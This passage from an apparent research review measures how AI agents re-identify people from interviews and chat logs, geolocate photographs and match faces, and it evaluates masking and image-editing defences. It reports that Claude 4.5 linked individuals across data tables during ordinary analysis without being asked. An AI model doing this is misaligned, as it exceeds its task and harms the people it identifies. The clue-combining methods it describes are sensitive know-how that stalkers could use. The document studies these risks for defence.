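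Without search, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still identified between 15% and 28% of the people. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older model, identified 2.8%.

Search also affected how often the agents named someone with confidence. Kimi K3 gave confident names for 39.4% of the interviews with search and 12.3% without it, and more than 93% of those names were right in both cases. DeepSeek-V4 Flash became overconfident without search to check its bad guesses. The names it rated "very high" confidence were right 99% of the time with search and only 55% without it.

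### Discovery and corroboration

Even when an agent uses search, its queries can show whether it already had the name. Suppose the interviewee is a film-maker who has worked in Antarctica. If the agent's first query contains her name, it cannot have got the name from the search. If it first looks for documentaries about Antarctica, reads a page that mentions her and then searches for her name, it probably got the name from that page.

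Wen and Li call a success "corroboration" if the agent searched for the name before any result showed it, or in the same round of searches that first returned it. The same round counts because the agent can send several queries at once, and it writes them all before reading any of that round's results. They call a success "discovery" if the agent searched for the name only after a result had shown it. Successes in which the agent never searched for the name belong to neither group.

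They then checked the sorting by running Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash again without search on the people they had identified:

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corroboration, share of all interviews | 22.4% | 20.9% |
| Of these, still identified without search | 81% | 80% |
| Discovery, share of all interviews | 19.1% | 20.8% |
| Of these, still identified without search | 25% | 18% |

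The sorting works fairly well, since the models could usually name the person without search in the corroboration cases but usually not in the discovery cases. It still overstates how much search helped, because in about a fifth of the discovery cases the model could have named the person anyway. The model may, for example, have half-remembered the film-maker and looked up her films first. Across both groups, about half of these two models' successes did not depend on search.

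The Gemini models and GPT-5.6 Terra were as accurate as Kimi K3 but, unlike it, made three to five times as many discoveries as corroborations. Removing someone's pages from search results would therefore protect them better against these models than against Kimi K3.

The method also works only if the model searches for names. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 Mini searched for the interviewee by name in 0.1% of cases, compared with 33.8% when it reasoned at length. An agent that sends all its queries in one round cannot search for a name it has just discovered, so its query record is weaker evidence of where the name came from.

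In most failures, the right person never appeared in the agents' search results. Even the best configuration got the person's name into its results for only 53.3% of the interviews. When the right person did appear, the agents named them 91.2% of the time. That figure overstates how well the agents recognise someone they weren't already looking for, because it includes people they had searched for by name. When the agents missed someone who was in the results, they usually named somebody else instead of giving no name.

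### Who the subjects were

The 822 people are far more public than most people. More than half are journalists, film-makers, company founders, chief executives, professors or actors. All of them had chosen to identify themselves online, and the facts in their interviews came from web pages that still existed. Wen and Li warn against treating their results as an estimate of the risk to the general population.

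The 3.4% of real interviews that consistently led to one person gives some idea of the difference. It is not directly comparable with the 48%, because the agent used on the interviews ran on a weaker model and had to give the same name repeatedly. Still, the chance of identifying someone who has never promoted themselves online is probably much closer to 3.4% than to 48%.

Averaged across the configurations, the agents confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, so being well known was not enough to make someone easy to identify. A professor's university, field and publications are easy to look up and together usually fit one person, while an actor shares each film with a large cast. The actors' interviews also contained fewer facts about them, perhaps because film roles rarely come up in a conversation about using AI at work.

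The balance between memory and search also depends partly on the test. Hiding r/IAmA from the search results does not remove it from what a model trained on Reddit has memorised, so the test favours memory. All the agents used the same search service with a limit of ten searches, and a better service or a higher limit might shift the balance towards search.

Known answers can come from volunteers as well as from synthetic interviews. For *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) asked consenting volunteers to check what an agent had found out about them. They report that the agent matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost.

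### What hiding details achieves

Organisations that publish interviews or chat logs commonly run software over them that masks names, places, dates and similar details. Wen and Li tested this and several stronger measures on 143 interviews, each of which at least one configuration had already solved. That is why the accuracy in the first row is so much higher than 48%:

| Change to the interviews | Characters changed | Average accuracy | Kimi K3's accuracy |
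| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Names and similar details masked | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.0% |
| Identifying passages removed | 2.64% | 35.1% | 54.5% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

After masking, at least one configuration could still identify the speaker in 85.3% of the interviews. Average accuracy fell modestly, and even that drop may partly be chance, because Wen and Li chose interviews on which agents had already succeeded, and agents can fail when they repeat a task.

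Masking does so little because the software looks for particular kinds of words, while most of the clues are in ordinary words. The sentence "I ran a children's burns unit before I started writing thrillers about beekeepers" contains no name, place or date, but it probably fits only one person. The clues in Nadia's posts combined in the same way. Paraphrasing has the same weakness, because a paraphrase that keeps the meaning also keeps those clues.

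False details work better, and in 44 of the 143 interviews they prevented every configuration from identifying the person. But the replacements sometimes missed other passages that revealed the same fact. Several of the models that reason before answering detected the contradictions, treated them as transcript errors and still identified the right person. False details also make an interview much less useful for research and may lead an attacker to target someone else who fits them.

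Wen and Li trained a small model on records of successful attacks, including the agents' searches, to find passages worth removing. Removing those passages cut accuracy much more than masking did, but changed six times as much text. When they paraphrased the passages instead, the agents were slightly more accurate than on text that had been masked and then paraphrased.

Masking also gives real interviews little protection. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested 53 of Anthropic's interviews for which an agent had already found a convincing match. After masking, agents identified between 26 and 40 of them, depending on the model. The researchers then had a search agent point out the risky details in each interview and a language model rewrite those passages, which left at most 7 identifiable. The rewritten interviews kept 72–76% of the information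 that the researchers thought an analyst would want, compared with 96% after masking. As with AgentDoxx, these are the hard cases, because the study left out interviews from which nobody had been identified.

Ko and colleagues tried two other kinds of real text. One was the search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 without users' names. They picked 40 histories with recurring places, jobs or interests, and left out any in which people seemed to have searched for themselves. An agent with web access proposed 10 names that the researchers could support with public evidence, though they had no ground truth to check them against.

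They also gave an agent 30 masked ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most 12 people. It named one person, and this time they could confirm that the name belonged to a member of the group. Most of the conversations contained too little information to identify the user.

### Identification that nobody asked for

In all these tests the agent's task was to identify someone. Ko and colleagues also built a test, InferLink, to find out whether an agent would identify people while doing other work. The agent needs neither web search nor memorised knowledge for this test, because the people in it are invented and all the necessary data is provided.

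Each case consists of two tables of ten people, one with identities and one without. Only one person appears in both. The tables share five kinds of information, and two of these, such as an unusual number of refunds, are distinctive enough to identify that person. Some cases rely on personal traits and habits, some on places and times, and some on both.

The researchers kept the tables the same and changed only the request. In one case, the user asks whether customers who write more product reviews also spend more. In another version, the user asks whether any customer appears in both tables. In a third, the user suspects a particular customer of posting anonymous reviews and wants to find that customer's record. With 60 pairs of tables and three requests, there were 180 cases for each model. This is how often the models picked out the right person:

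| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular person | 72% | 85% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 identified someone in about three-quarters of the cases where nobody had asked it to. None of the models refused an ordinary request, and they had no obvious reason to.

Most of the ordinary tasks did not require matching people, although their design may have encouraged it. Ko and colleagues designed the tasks to need more than one table, and matching the rows is a natural way to combine two tables. But GPT-5 scored 0.87 out of 1 for completing the tasks and rarely identified anyone. Claude 4.5 scored 0.97, so matching people may have helped with the last few.

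Adding an instruction not to link records across the tables cut Claude 4.5's rate on ordinary requests from 77% to 7%, and its score for completing them fell only to 0.92. When the user asked about a particular person, the same instruction cut the completion score from 0.99 to 0.45, because the model also stopped doing legitimate parts of the work.

Matching is easy when a table lists only ten people. A real company's records might contain thousands of customers, many of them nearly alike, and Ko and colleagues left such cases for later work. Their separate test on the Netflix Prize data, mentioned in the previous section, is closer to a search of records that size. Agents without web access had to find one person among 1,000 from a few ratings, after the researchers had changed about half of the ratings by one star and shifted the dates by up to three weeks.

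The earlier figures, 79.2% for the agents and 56.0% for the classical method, come from a comparison using GPT-5 and only two ratings. The comparison slightly favours GPT-5 because the classical method allowed for date errors of up to two weeks. When it allowed for three weeks, it found 60.2%. Claude 4.5 found 53.3%, fewer than the classical method at either setting, and its results varied widely between samples. With eight ratings, both models and the classical method found at least 97%, so the language models added almost nothing.

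## Working out where a photograph was taken

A model placed Nadia in one district of her city using only the view from her kitchen window. People have long solved such puzzles for fun, and GeoGuessr, an online game in which players work out where they are in Google Street View, has a world championship. General-purpose models can now do this too, but their accuracy depends so heavily on the photographs that the same model can look dangerous in one test and almost harmless in another.

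### How a model combines clues

*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model located a photograph of a shopping street with flats above the shops. The model first listed visible details, including the shops Sephora and Blue Nile, a faint sign for Pinstripes in the distance, red kerbs and modern black streetlights. The buildings and road markings suggested a wealthy American suburb, and the mix of businesses suggested Texas. All three businesses have branches in Domain Northside, a development in Austin, and the layout of the street matched. The model then worked out which block of flats the photographer had probably been standing in.

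Each of these businesses has branches elsewhere, but few places have all three. The model could also search the web at each step, so it did not have to rely on its training data for information about Austin's shops.

Finding a photograph's rough location takes different clues from finding its exact one. Shi and colleagues examined the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Flash on photographs it had located correctly. When the model came within 1 km, it mentioned signs in 69% of cases, small street furniture in 66% and architecture in 56%. When it came only within 200 km, it mostly mentioned the type of environment (80%), plants (75%) and climate (75%). Palm trees and dry hills might suggest southern California, but finding the street usually takes something like a shop sign.

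Few people would think to hide some of the details that help locate a photograph. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the clues mentioned in three models' outputs into 102 categories. The ten most common include licence plates, house numbers, the quality of the light, and waste bins, whose colours and logos differ from city to city.

A model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determined its answer, so covering up a clue is a better test of whether that clue mattered. Luo and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 a picture of a church in Suzhou, China, and it named the church. When they hid the building's steel cross, it could name only the city. But o3 still found the exact spot in a picture of Cleveland, Ohio, after they hid the main clue, because it could use the waterfront and the railway tracks instead. *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar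 result for a street in Columbus, where the model could still work out the location from the other shops after a Tiffany & Co. shopfront was removed.

### Photographs of people and their homes

Older test sets consist mostly of landmarks and street scenes. Luo and colleagues wanted to study photographs that could help someone find a person's home, so they took 500 with iPhones in six parts of California, posing for many of them themselves. They called the set DoxBench, after "doxing", which means publishing somebody's address or other private details.

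The photographs are grouped into three levels of sensitivity. The least sensitive show a recognisable person away from home, as in a selfie on a street. Those in the middle level show a home or the area right next to it, but no person as the main subject. The most sensitive show a recognisable person at home.

Another 46 of the 500 photographs show the surroundings mainly as a reflection, for example in a car door. The idea came from the case of Ena Matsuoka, a Japanese singer whose stalker reportedly used the reflection in her eyes in a selfie to find where she lived.

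Luo and colleagues asked 13 models where each photograph was taken, using a short prompt with no guidance. They also recruited 268 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants could search the internet but had less than six months' experience of locating photographs, so they represent a nosy neighbour reasonably well but a police investigator poorly.

This table shows how the people and some of the models did with one guess per photograph:

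| | Share answered | Median error | Mean error | Placed within 564 m | GLARE score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-expert humans | 99.1% | 37.22 km | 140.08 km | 6.0% | 1,310 |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.35 km | 11.26 km | 17.4% | 1,634 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.63 km | 14.75 km | 19.7% | 1,702 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.5% | 6.07 km | 15.24 km | 13.8% | 1,647 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.40 km | 2.01 km | 6.0% | 390 |
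| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 30.86 km | 166.61 km | 7.5% | 1,219 |

The 564 m (1,850 feet) distance comes from California's privacy law, which treats a location as "precise" if it places someone within that radius. GPT-5 located nearly three times as many photographs this precisely as the humans did, and its median error was less than an eighth of theirs.

The comparison of medians is a little unfair to the humans because each median covers only the photographs that were answered. The humans tried nearly all of the photographs, while GPT-5 skipped about a fifth, which may have been the hard ones. The means probably leave out some very large errors, since an appendix that gives the same distances for most of the models notes that the researchers had filtered out outliers. The 564 m column is a better comparison because it counts a missing answer as a failure.

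Even a correct answer at this distance seldom identifies an address, because a circle with a radius of 564 m covers 1 km², which can contain thousands of homes. Luo and colleagues also counted how often each model got the right census block, roughly a single street block, and o3 did so for 34 photographs. Xu and colleagues reused the DoxBench photographs to test GPT-5, which got the right state for 91% of them, the right city for 32% and the right street for 13%.

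Xu and colleagues also cite the DoxBench paper for "de-anonymization" success rates of up to 99% that reveal people's home addresses. That number probably comes from o3, whose answers fell in the right metropolitan area 99% of the time. The Los Angeles area has millions of residents, so identifying the metropolitan area does not reveal someone's home address.

The most sensitive photographs were the hardest to locate. The share placed within 564 m fell by about 11 percentage points from the lowest sensitivity level to the middle one, and by another 3 points at the highest. It was under 4% for the reflections, although o3 recognised the Century City district of Los Angeles from buildings reflected in the sensor of a self-driving car.

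These results could overstate the risk, because the researchers deliberately included details such as house numbers and licence plates in their scenes. They could also understate it, because the attacker in this test has only one picture and knows nothing else about the person. DoxBench has no pictures taken inside private homes, which would probably be harder to locate.

### What the GLARE score adds up

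The last column of the table combines how often a model answers with how close its answers are. Luo and colleagues call it the Geolocation Leakage and Risk Estimate, or GLARE:

GLARE = 100 × [*H*(*v*) + *v* × log₂(*A* / (π × *d*₅₀ × *d̄*))]

Here *v* is the share of photographs for which the model gave a usable answer, *A* is the land area of the Earth (148 million km²), *d*₅₀ is the median error and *d̄* is the mean error. The formula uses π × *d*₅₀ × *d̄* as the area an attacker would still have to search after an answer. The logarithm gives the number of bits needed to narrow the Earth's land down to that area, counted as in the search for Nadia.

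The first term, *H*(*v*) = −*v* log₂ *v* − (1 − *v*) log₂(1 − *v*), is an upper limit on what an attacker could learn from whether the model answers at all. Its maximum is 1 bit, when the model answers half the time.

| Step | GPT-5 | Humans | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share answered, *v* | 0.784 | 0.991 | 0.130 |
| Area left to search | 154 km² | 16,380 km² | 2.5 km² |
| Bits per answer | 19.9 | 13.1 | 25.8 |
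| Bits per answer × *v* | 15.6 | 13.0 | 3.3 |
| *H*(*v*) | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| Sum × 100 | 1,634 | 1,310 | 390 |

Luo and colleagues multiply scores by 100 to make them easier to compare but still label them in bits, so GPT-5's score of 1,634 means 16.3 bits per photograph. Its answers leave about a hundredth of the area that the humans' answers do, so the difference in skill is larger than the ratio of 1,634 to 1,310 suggests.

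GLARE combines willingness and ability in one number, which makes GPT-4o look bad at locating photographs when it mostly didn't answer. Its score is less than a third of the humans', yet it placed the same share of all the photographs within 564 m as the humans did. It answered only 13% of them and was within 564 m on nearly half of those.

It could do much more than its score suggests. When Luo and colleagues had GPT-4o reason about the visual clues before answering, it answered 74% of the photographs that it had previously left unanswered, with a median error of 15.5 km. This is far worse than 0.4 km, so the few photographs it had answered at first were probably easy ones, but it is still less than half the humans' median error. (Whether a model ought to answer depends on the picture, which Yang et al. (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*,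 test separately.)

GLARE also assumes that the attacker starts out knowing only that the photograph was taken somewhere on land. Recognising California then provides about 8.5 bits, more than half of GPT-5's score, but many attackers would already know that much. Suppose a woman's former husband knows that she has moved to a city that covers 500 km². If a model narrows this to 154 km², he gains only 1.7 bits. If her photograph is one of those that GPT-5 places within 564 m, he gains about 9 bits. The share of very close answers therefore matters much more to her than the model's typical error, but GLARE uses only the typical error.

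### One model, several kinds of photograph

Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested 25 models on four sets of photographs. This research lies behind the February 2026 report from Privacy International, which warns of tracking, commercial misuse and dangers that fall particularly on women. GPT-4.1 did best overall. Adding its DoxBench result shows how much its accuracy depended on the pictures:

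| Photographs | GPT-4.1's answers within the distance | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 images like social media posts | 61.0% | 1 km |
| 237 images from the photo site Flickr | 23.2% | 1 km |
| 3,000 images from Flickr | 19.1% | 1 km |
| DoxBench | 13.8% | 564 m |
| 500 street-view images from around the world | 11.6% | 100 km |

The gap between the first row and the last is wider than it looks, because a circle with a radius of 100 km has 10,000 times the area of one with a radius of 1 km. Grainge and colleagues conclude that the models do poorly on generic street scenes but worryingly well on the kind of pictures people post.

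Much of this gap probably comes from text in the images. About 85% of the images in the first set contain text, such as a shop name, that a model can read and match to information it has memorized. A randomly chosen stretch of road often has none. The 61% success rate at finding the street is therefore a fair estimate of the risk for someone who posts pictures from cafés and shopping streets, but not for personal photographs in general. For a picture of somebody's front garden, the DoxBench figure is a better guide.

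Refusals affect these results too. Averaged over the four sets, o3 named the right city more often than any other model, but it placed only 37% of the images in the first set within 1 km of where they were taken. It refused or gave no coordinates about a third of the time. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini did so 61% of the time, mostly by refusing. The best open-weight model, Qwen-2.5-72B, nearly always answered and placed 36% of the images within 1 km.

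A model might also have seen some of the test photographs in training, along with their captions or coordinates. This is quite possible for the smaller Flickr set, which researchers have used since 2008. Even so, GPT-4.1 located less than a quarter of those images to within 1 km, which suggests that being public for years does not make a picture easy to locate.

New photographs avoid the problem only until someone publishes them. DoxBench was new when Luo and colleagues used it to test 2025 models, but it is now online, along with its locations. Shi and colleagues later ran a test with 525 photographs, only 46 of them their own. The rest came from existing datasets, including 97 from DoxBench, so a model released in 2026 could have been trained on many of them.

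The models in the table above all date from 2025 or earlier, and the image sets have gaps in coverage. Grainge and colleagues think the differences in accuracy between sets come mostly from what the models were trained on, and the internet has far more pictures of some countries than of others. About half of the images that resemble social media posts are from the United States, while the street-view images come from 225 countries and territories and include many rural and non-Western places. Regional bias could therefore explain part of the fall in accuracy from 61% to 11.6%. The study doesn't report accuracy by region, so the effect of this bias can't be separated from that of the lack of text.

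The other tests cannot settle the question because they have little data from the places where a bias would matter most. DoxBench covers only California. The test by Shi and colleagues includes 39 photographs from Africa and 199 from North America. Street View has little or no imagery of mainland China and much of Russia and Africa, so tests that rely on it leave out several places where a government might want to locate its critics.

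Low average accuracy in a region would also do little to protect any one person there. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a model located a photograph from Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, with an error of 0 km.

### Agents that zoom, move and search

Most results so far come from models that were shown a photograph and answered immediately. A person seriously trying to locate the photograph would enlarge any shop signs and search for the names on them, and models can now do this too.

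Luo and colleagues compared o3 with and without such tools on 50 Street View images from across the United States. It placed 17 images (34%) within 564 m with tools and 8 (16%) without them. The sample is small, so the true size of that difference is uncertain. The median error was 1.09 km with tools and 6.42 km without them. Their comparison on DoxBench looks larger, but it used only pictures on which o3 had already failed without tools. Some of those answers would have improved on a second attempt even without tools.

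Shi and colleagues offer a better comparison, with more photographs from more countries. They removed famous landmarks and anything that directly gave away the location. They then tested GPT-5-mini in three ways:

| Method | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question | 7.6% | 39.2% |
| Direct question with web search | 11.0% | 37.5% |
| Listing clues first, then narrowing down with web search | 17.0% | 48.4% |

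Web search alone made the model better at identifying the street, but not the city, perhaps because general knowledge is usually enough to recognise a city, while finding a particular junction requires looking something up. Working through the clues in order helped with both.

Gemini 3 Flash did better with the third method, placing 25.7% of the photographs within 1 km and 58.5% within 25 km. Its median error was 9 km and its mean error 521 km, so most of its guesses were fairly close and a few were very far off. Processing all 525 photographs cost $95, or less than 20 cents each. Both models are small and cheap, and a stronger one might well do better.

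*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, but not the newer Fable 5.2. Its 23 models could turn, zoom and move through stored Street View images for up to 40 steps. One task was to give the coordinates of the starting point. For 42 of these starting points, the researchers had guesses from finalists at the GeoGuessr world championship.

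A perfect guess earns 5,000 points, and the score falls as the distance grows. Opus 4.8 averaged 4,352 points, the score for a guess 207 km off. The better of the two GeoGuessr finalists' guesses in each round averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to 70 km. Taking the better guess each time overstates how well a single finalist would do. The finalists had only a minute per round, but they could place their guesses on a map, and the models had no map. These results suggest that the best players are still more accurate than the model, but very few stalkers are that skilled.

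These points are a poor measure of privacy risk. A guess that is 1 km off earns about 4,997 points and one that is 10 km off earns about 4,967, although the first could lead someone to a neighbourhood and the second might not be in the right town. Another task, in which Mao and colleagues asked for the name of a place, gives a better idea of precision. The five strongest models got the country right in 81–89% of cases and the street in 27–45%. There were only 11 questions about streets, so each of these models got between three and five right.

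Moving around did not help the models much. Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher when it had to stay in place (4,646 points), and most of the other models also improved, because moving used up steps that they needed for answering. When the researchers hid the top or bottom half of every view, Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score, while GPT-5.5 kept 52% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 33%. The strongest model therefore needs little visual information, although it could still turn to look in every direction, which is impossible with an ordinary photograph.

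Web search had mixed effects. It improved the scores of 7 of 13 models on the championship locations, but of only 4 on 80 other locations that the researchers picked. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, nearly doubled its championship score, mainly because it stopped giving up. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored zero on all 42 championship locations because it used up its 40 steps searching. A real attacker can allow more steps, so this failure is mostly due to the test's limit.

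Some models with low scores also guessed well when they answered. GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points on the 80 other locations, but it gave coordinates for fewer than a third of them. On those it averaged 4,324 points, more than the 4,221 that GPT-5.4 averaged while answering all 80. GPT-5.2 may have answered only the easy ones, as GPT-4o probably did on DoxBench. Even so, its average across all 80 reflects how readily it guesses more than how well it can locate a place.

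The 80 locations also provide a check on memorisation. The championship rounds were broadcast, so models might have learned the answers in training. If so, they should do worse on the other 80, but 19 of the 23 models did better on those. Memorised broadcasts therefore don't seem to explain the results, although the models may have been trained on other pictures of the same streets.

None of these tests covers everything an investigator might try. *GEO-Detective* (2026), for example, describes an agent that also uses reverse image search, which looks for similar pictures online. If a café has posted a photograph of its own terrace, the search could find that photograph without any reasoning about trees or kerbs.

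### What editing a photograph protects

Several groups have tried to protect photographs by changing them before their owners post them. One approach is to remove or blur the clues, but a model can often use others, as the Cleveland and Columbus pictures showed. When Shi and colleagues used software to remove the most revealing details, GPT-5-mini still placed 10.9% of the photographs within 1 km, down from 17.0%.

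Planting false clues works better. Shi and colleagues' tool, GeoShift, picks a distant place with a similar climate and landscape, then changes about three details in the photograph to match that place. This reduced the share of photographs that GPT-5-mini placed within 1 km of their true location to 2.5%, and cut Gemini 3 Flash's share from 25.7% to 3.8%. Each edit took about 36 seconds and cost around 6 cents.

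The larger drawback is that the photograph is no longer accurate. In one example, a picture of a ship in San Diego ends up with a different ship's name, an Australian flag and a sign reading "Sydney". A person hiding from a stalker might accept such changes, but they would ruin a news photograph or a record of a protest.

The protection is also incomplete. When Gemini 3 Flash was allowed three guesses, one was within 1 km of the true location for 9% of the edited photographs. In about two-thirds of GeoShift's failures, the model detected that the clues conflicted and rejected the false ones. Posting several pictures of the same street would make the false clues easier to detect, because separate edits might point to different cities.

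Xu and colleagues' tool, GeoCloak, changes a single clue in a photograph. It reduced GPT-5's accuracy on DoxBench from 32% to 9% for the city and from 13% to 3% for the street, but GPT-5 still got the country right 83% of the time. This protection would be enough for someone who only wants to hide their address, but perhaps not for a refugee who does not want a government to know which country they fled to.

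Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, instead make slight changes across the whole image that are meant to mislead models but be invisible to people. They report that five commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, then placed fewer than 5% of the photographs within 1 km of where they were taken. The picture still shows the real scene. But an attacker can save a photograph and try again with a later model, and Shi and colleagues warn that invisible changes that fool today's models may not fool later ones.

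## Matching faces and naming people in photographs

The last step in identifying Nadia was to compare a half-turned face in one of her pictures with ten portraits on a hospital website. A stalker who has photographed a stranger on a train has no such shortlist and must find the name another way.

### Three routes to a name

A model can compare two pictures and judge whether they show the same person. This reveals the person's name only if one of the pictures is already labeled with it, as the hospital portraits are.

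A model can also recognise someone from its training data, without a second picture to compare. This works only for people whose photographs often appear online with their names, such as presidents and film stars.

Finally, a model can get the name from something other than the face. The person may be wearing a name badge, or an image search may find the same photograph on a rowing club's website with a caption that names them. Even a model that is very poor at comparing faces could identify someone this way.

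In most published tests, a model judges whether two faces match. These tests are meant to measure how well it compares faces, but many use pictures of celebrities, and a model that recognises the same politician in both pictures doesn't have to compare anything. Tests in which a model names a single famous face measure memory. Tests of image search mostly cover objects, places and well-known people.

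### How a face becomes a number

Dedicated face recognition software turns each face into an embedding, a list of numbers like those the LinkedIn attack used for profiles. Its developers train it on large collections of labelled faces so that two pictures of the same person get similar numbers even if the lighting or hairstyle has changed. The software calculates how similar two embeddings are and reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold.

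A face-matching system's false-match rate is the share of pairs of different people that it accepts as the same person, and its miss rate is the share of same-person pairs that it rejects. Raising the similarity threshold for accepting a pair lowers the false-match rate and raises the miss rate. Researchers often summarise a system by its equal error rate, the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal.

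A general model instead receives both pictures and a question. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, asked for a yes or no, which leaves no threshold to adjust. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, asked how likely a match was on a scale from 0 to 100, so that they could apply thresholds to the answers. This works only if a model uses enough of the scale. One of the nine models they tested gave only two scores throughout, so they had to leave it out.

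### From one pair to a million

A false-match rate of 0.1% is low enough for Nadia's ten portraits, but it would produce many false matches in a large collection. If the false-match rate is *f* and the collection holds *N* other people, the expected number of false matches is *N* × *f*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. That chance is about 1% with ten portraits and 63% with 1,000. A collection of a million would produce about 1,000 false matches, so even if the software also found the right person, only about one in 1,000 results would be correct.

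Looking only at the highest-scoring results helps an investigator if the right face scores higher than every lookalike, but a larger collection is likely to contain closer lookalikes. The formula also treats false matches as independent, but people are more likely to be mistaken for their relatives or for others of the same age, sex and ethnicity.

Measuring a false-match rate as low as one in a million takes millions of pairs of different people. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel used 3,000 such pairs from each of their main datasets. Tests of this size can show how a model would do with a short list of suspects, but not with a whole country's identity photographs.

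General models are also too slow for very large searches. Dedicated software converts each face into a list of numbers once and then compares the lists, while a general model has to process every pair of faces. At one second per pair, checking one face against a million others would take more than 11 days, although someone with enough money could run many copies at once. It would make more sense to produce a shortlist with dedicated software and check it with a general model, much as the LinkedIn attack used embeddings first and then reasoning.

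### How well general models compare faces

The test by Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, called FaceRecBench, covers 27 open-weight models. Each of its main datasets has 6,000 pairs of pictures, half of them showing the same person, so guessing would score 50%. This table compares the best general model, Qwen2-VL-7B, with a dedicated system:

| Pictures (dataset) | Qwen2-VL-7B | Dedicated system |
| --- | --- | --- |
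| Ordinary photographs from the web (LFW) | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| Both faces from the front (CFP-FF) | 93.1% | 99.99% |
| One face from the front, one in profile (CFP-FP) | 86.9% | 98.3% |
| Very different poses (CPLFW) | 75.3% | 92.1% |
| Different ages (CALFW) | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| Taken up to 30 years apart (AgeDB-30) | 66.0% | 98.3% |
| Average | 81.1% | 97.3% |

The general model does fairly well on easy pairs and badly on faces that have aged. Nine of the 27 models averaged within one percentage point of guessing. Larger models were not reliably better. For example, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL averaged 70.3%, while the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 76.6%. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel left out commercial models because the datasets' licences barred them from sending the pictures to other companies.

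These models are old by now. Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, tested newer open-weight models on 200,000 pairs from LFW, the collection of web photographs in the first row above. Their best model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, seems at first to have overtaken dedicated software:

| System | Equal error rate | Missed at 0.1% false matches | Missed at 0.01% false matches |
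| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 6.9% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.5% | 15.5% | 42.7% |
| MagFace (dedicated) | 5.6% | 6.1% | 6.2% |
| AdaFace (dedicated) | 5.6% | 6.1% | 6.1% |

The equal error rates probably make the dedicated systems look worse than they are. Their miss rate hardly changes with the threshold, which suggests they could not use about 6% of the same-person pairs. One possible reason is that the software sometimes cropped the wrong face from a picture of several people. The dedicated system in FaceRecBench made errors on only 0.2% of its pairs from the same collection.

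Estrada-Real and colleagues also gave the general models the whole image, but gave the dedicated systems only a small crop of the face. They told the general models to ignore the background and clothing, but a model may not be able to do so completely. They warn that the models' training data may have included this public dataset.

The last column matters most for a search, because even a false-match rate of 0.01% would mean about 100 false matches in a collection of a million. At that rate, Gemma 4 misses more than a fifth of the true pairs. Part of the problem is that the general models mostly give scores in steps of 0.05. If many different-person pairs share a high score such as 0.90, any threshold must accept or reject all of them together.

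When Gemma 4 received the pictures together with the scores and explanations from two other models, its equal error rate fell to 1.1%, but it still missed 31% of the true pairs at the strictest setting.

Cameras that work in the dark make the comparison harder still. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel) tested how well models match ordinary colour photographs with infrared and thermal images. At a false-match rate of 1%, Qwen3-VL-8B found 86% of the true pairs in a near-infrared dataset of 51 people, but only 35% in one of 725 people. A dedicated system trained only on colour photographs found at least 99.8% in both.

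Thermal images, which record heat, were hard for all the systems. Qwen3-VL-8B found 4% of the true pairs in the smaller dataset, the colour-trained system found 30%, and a system adapted to such images found 82%. Showing Qwen3-VL-8B one matching and one non-matching example before each near-infrared question raised its equal error rate from 2.9% to 8.8%.

### Errors in different ethnic groups

The study by Öztürk and colleagues asked whether small open-weight models make more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others. Eight of their nine models were general ones, and the ninth, FaceLLM-8B, had extra training on faces. They used two datasets, IJB-C and RFW. This table gives the equal error rates of the best general model and FaceLLM-8B:

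| Group | Qwen2-VL-7B on IJB-C | FaceLLM-8B on IJB-C | Qwen2-VL-7B on RFW | FaceLLM-8B on RFW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| African | 6.3% | 4.7% | 39.6% | 35.3% |
| White | 9.1% | 5.5% | 34.6% | 27.9% |
| East Asian | 7.5% | 4.3% | 24.4% | 21.2% |
| South Asian | 6.0% | 4.0% | 34.1% | 29.1% |

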